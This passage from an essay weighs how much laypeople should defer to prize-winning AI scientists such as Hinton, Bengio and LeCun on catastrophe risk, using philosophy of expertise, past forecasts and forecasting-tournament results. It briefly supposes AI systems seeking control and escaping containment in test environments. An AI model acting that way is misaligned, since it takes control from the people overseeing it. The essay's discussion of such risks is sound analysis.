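| How organisations test, release and contain AI | Safety engineers, security specialists, sociologists | Very little; Sifakis's model checking helps engineers test designs |
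| How states compete and reach agreements | Historians, political scientists | None; Hellman has studied the risk of nuclear war since the 1980s, but didn't win for that |
| How to forecast rare events | Forecasting researchers, risk analysts | Little; Pearl's work deals with reasoning from uncertain evidence |

A prize-winner's expertise may not cover the question that most affects the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 90% chance that AI will far surpass people this century, a 40% chance that such systems would then seek control, a 50% chance that companies and governments would fail to stop them, and a 50% chance that humanity would never recover. Multiplying these gives a 9% risk of catastrophe. If an expert on neural networks persuades this person to lower the first figure to 50%, the risk falls to 5%. If an expert on containment instead persuades them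 to lower the third figure to 5%, the risk falls to 0.9%.

### Judging matters outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) says experts trespass when they pass judgement in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't have the effects he claimed. Makers of vitamin C tablets helped pay for his vitamin C campaign.

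Ballantyne thinks experts often trespass on other fields without noticing, because many questions need evidence or techniques from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also such a question. Ballantyne thinks experts who realise they lack another field's evidence or skills should become less confident, learn that field, or keep to narrower claims. Hinton could say only that agents will probably seek control if companies keep training them as they do now, and let others judge whether companies will keep doing so.

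Bengio has done the most to learn the other fields. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, in which about 100 experts reviewed the evidence on AI's risks. That work gave him a reason to read specialists in diplomacy and argue with them, though it didn't make him one.

Some experts who judge questions outside their field say that their skills carry over. Ballantyne discusses a 1941 experiment in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. The principle helped because it applied equally at both depths. Similarly, what Hinton knows about training networks probably applies to larger networks, but it is much less useful for predicting how a company will behave when a competitor is ahead.

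LeCun can equally be accused of trespassing, because his low estimate depends on builders using good guardrails and on the first failures being small, which are largely questions about organisations. Ballantyne allows that conclusive evidence from an expert's own field can justify confidence, but LeCun would need evidence that strong to justify calling a sudden jump in ability "utterly impossible".

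Levy and Varley are more forgiving in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know how and to whom to defer. On this view, a winner may talk about international agreements if he takes the specialists' debates about them very seriously.

### Experience counts for more than credentials

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it intelligently with people who contribute. Its main example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their land in 1986. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew things about sheep and rainwater on those hills that the government's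 scientists didn't, and the scientists were wrong to ignore them.

Collins and Evans conclude that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialisms. By this reasoning, an engineer who spends every day trying to stop agents escaping from test environments may know more about containment than any prize-winner. Collins and Evans also recognise "referred expertise", which managers of large scientific projects have because they once did similar research. LeCun and Bengio both led large laboratories, so they are probably better than most outsiders at judging work close to their own.

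People outside a dispute can also become overconfident about it. Collins and Evans observe that scientists just outside a controversy often become certain before the scientists inside it, because they hear a simplified account. A winner who learns about alignment experiments from summaries may underrate how much the experimenters themselves disagree, whether the summaries are alarming or reassuring.

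Some subjects may never produce a settled answer. Collins and Evans give the example of global warming, where history happens only once and the outcome depends on what people decide to do. AI catastrophe is similar, because a warning can change what happens. If governments act on Hinton's warnings and nothing terrible follows, people may conclude that he was wrong, even if he was right about what would have happened otherwise.

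Collins and Evans also separate technical questions, on which people with relevant experience should have a larger say, from political ones, on which everyone affected has a right to be heard. Sutton's experience gives his views on learning agents extra weight, but his opinion that people should welcome succession by AI deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

### Goldman's tests, applied to Hinton and LeCun

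In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't assess a subject directly could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He suggested looking at their arguments, credentials, interests, biases, and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each.

A layperson usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but can notice whether each side answers the other's objections. In the 2019 debate, LeCun answered Russell's coffee-robot argument by pointing to safeguards, but he had no good answer when Bengio asked about builders who leave them out. This slightly favours Hinton's side, although Hinton has no method for building maternal instincts into AI. This test can't settle whether LeCun's guardrails would work, because judging that takes technical knowledge. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that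 someone debates well.

Seven of the nine winners who have spoken about the danger are concerned, which seems to favour Hinton. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the danger is serious, and thinks Hinton would give a warning 60% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't. His warning doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If Bengio would then agree with Hinton 70% of the time whether or not Hinton was right, his agreement adds nothing. If he would agree 80% of the time when Hinton was right and 40% when Hinton was wrong, his agreement doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80%.

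Bengio probably falls between these cases. He has worked with Hinton for decades, but different events alarmed him and he has developed his own argument. Goldman would also object to treating the nine as a fair sample, since campaigners collected signatures from people who already agreed. The thousands of researchers AI Impacts surveyed are a better sample, and their median estimate of 5% supports neither man.

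Credentials don't help us choose between the two men, because both hold the same prize and Hinton's Nobel rewarded much the same work. Goldman regards a credential as agreement among established experts that someone has mastered a field's methods. Neither prize committee had to endorse a winner's views about extinction.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Comparing interests slightly favours Hinton, because LeCun's company gives him the more obvious conflict, while Hinton's investment in Cohere gives him a reason to play down the danger. But LeCun held his opinion long before he had his company. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole research community is much harder for outsiders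 to detect.

### What the winners forecast before

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence. Many expert claims that a layperson can't judge at first are easy to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. The table applies this test to some well-known forecasts by Turing Award winners and a few largely forgotten ones.

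| Date | Winner | Forecast | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon, with Allen Newell | A computer would be world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| 1965 | Simon | Within twenty years machines could do "any work a man can do" | Wrong in 1985, and still wrong in 2026 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Within a generation, "few compartments of intellect" would be beyond machines | Wrong in the 1990s, but much closer to the truth in 2026 |
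| 1970 | Minsky, quoted in Life magazine | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Wrong; Minsky disputed the quotation |
| May 2015 | Hinton, in the Guardian | Computers would have something like common sense within a decade | Roughly right |
| November 2015 | Hinton, in the New Yorker | Human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" | Not yet due, but he now expects it much sooner |
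| 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about the job as a whole |
| 2016 | LeCun | Machines would do most of their learning from data that nobody had labelled | Right; developers train language models this way first |
| January 2022 | LeCun | No language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table | Wrong within about a year |
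| March 2023 | LeCun | Language models that write one piece of text at a time are "doomed", because errors accumulate | Largely wrong so far |

Simon and Minsky, both early leaders in AI, were far too optimistic about how quickly it would progress. Minsky could also be too pessimistic. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert wrote of their intuition that extending simple neural networks to several layers would be "sterile". Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later won the Turing Award for showing how much multilayer networks could do.

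Hinton's remark about radiologists showed fairly good judgment about neural networks but poor judgment about hospitals. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto. Software has since become very good at finding many abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for decisions. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

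In 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. By early 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In 2023 he argued that if each new piece of text has a probability e of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 pieces and about 0.005% for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Developers have since trained models to check and revise their work, and these models now solve problems that require very long chains of reasoning. They still invent facts, so LeCun was partly right that they are unreliable.

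These records give a slight reason to discount LeCun's claims about what language models can't do, but no comparable reason to trust Hinton's dates. In 2015 Hinton expected human-level AI to arrive later than he now does, and his 2016 forecast about radiology was too early.

The few forecasts people remember are also a poor guide to a scientist's record. Suppose a scientist makes 100 forecasts and 70 come true. If writers keep repeating one in five of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes, the public will remember about six failures and one success. Critics of AI have quoted Simon's chess forecast for decades, but hardly anyone quotes Hinton's prediction about common sense. A fair test would use every dated forecast a winner has made, but nobody has compiled such a list.

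### How well do experts forecast?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did something similar for political experts. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting on politics and economics, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue. Specialists forecast little better in their own areas than outside them. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and the experts journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate.

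Tetlock later identified much better forecasters, known as superforecasters, in a tournament that American intelligence agencies began in 2011. They break questions into parts, look up how often similar events have happened, and revise their estimates often. But most of their questions had answers within about a year. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones.

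Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament show how much specialist knowledge helped in forecasting AI. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

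| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of school competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. This may be partly because they tend to expect a lot from technology. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both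 groups did no better than a rule that simply continued the current trend.

The institute also found no link between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of extinction risk. So LeCun's mistakes about language models don't show that he is wrong about catastrophe, nor would a good score show that a worried forecaster is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does report that, after taking stock of recent progress, both groups expected AI to have more impact in the spring of 2026 than they had nine months before.

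Forecasters who worry about AI catastrophe have track records too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who answered questions about 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They did much worse on business and public opinion. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. People who forecast AI's abilities well could still misjudge how society would respond,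 as Hinton did with radiology.

AI models now roughly match superforecasters on one set of forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But nobody can check the accuracy of the models' forecasts about extinction either.

### For and against deference

People in the field learn about some AI progress early. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI, but that skill at forecasting near-term events may not extend to radically new ones. Hinton hears about progress from former students at the leading companies. Retired winners without such contacts have less early information, and the company leaders who have it also have products to sell.

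The winners' long experience with the technology also counts for something. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun persisted with neural networks and were good judges of what the method could eventually do, though they were often wrong about when. A reader can rule out ignorance of how the machines learn as an explanation for Hinton and Bengio's warnings of serious danger or for LeCun's confidence.

A warning is easier to believe when it goes against the speaker's own interests. American courts apply a similar idea when they admit some second-hand statements that were damaging to the people who made them. Hinton and Bengio have cast doubt on the value of their own life's work, which few scientists do lightly. LeCun deserves the same credit for criticising language models while Meta, his employer, was spending heavily on them. This is evidence that all three are sincere, but they could still be mistaken.

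The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes much further and questions deference to experts in general. He argues that experts have much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. His argument is too sweeping for subjects with quick feedback, where doctors and engineers clearly outperform laypeople. It is more persuasive about AI catastrophe, where no expert has learned from seeing a forecast come true. The adversarial collaboration also found that weeks of discussion with specialists barely moved well-informed sceptics.

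A reader who takes both men seriously still has to decide how to combine their views. Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, which has a midpoint of 15%. LeCun has given no figure, but if he would accept 0.1%, the simple average is about 7.6%. Averaging the log-odds instead, which gives more influence to the confident view, produces about 1.3%. The simple average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two is probably right but can't tell which. The lower figure makes sense only if LeCun's confidence is justified, and his unfinished design and his record on language models make that doubtful. Either figure is high enough to justify serious research on the danger, but they could lead to different conclusions about a ban.

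Sutton's maxim "There are no authorities in science" (Sutton and Linke) is good advice for scientists, who can repeat an experiment or check a proof. Most people can't, so they have to rely on somebody. They can still follow the maxim in part by asking a winner for reasons instead of a number, and by giving those reasons more weight if they concern how networks learn than if they concern what companies or governments will do. The maxim applies to Sutton too. His long experience with learning agents is a good reason to listen when he explains how they acquire distant goals, but his claim that superintelligent agents will be an "unalloyed good" needs as much evidence as anyone else's.
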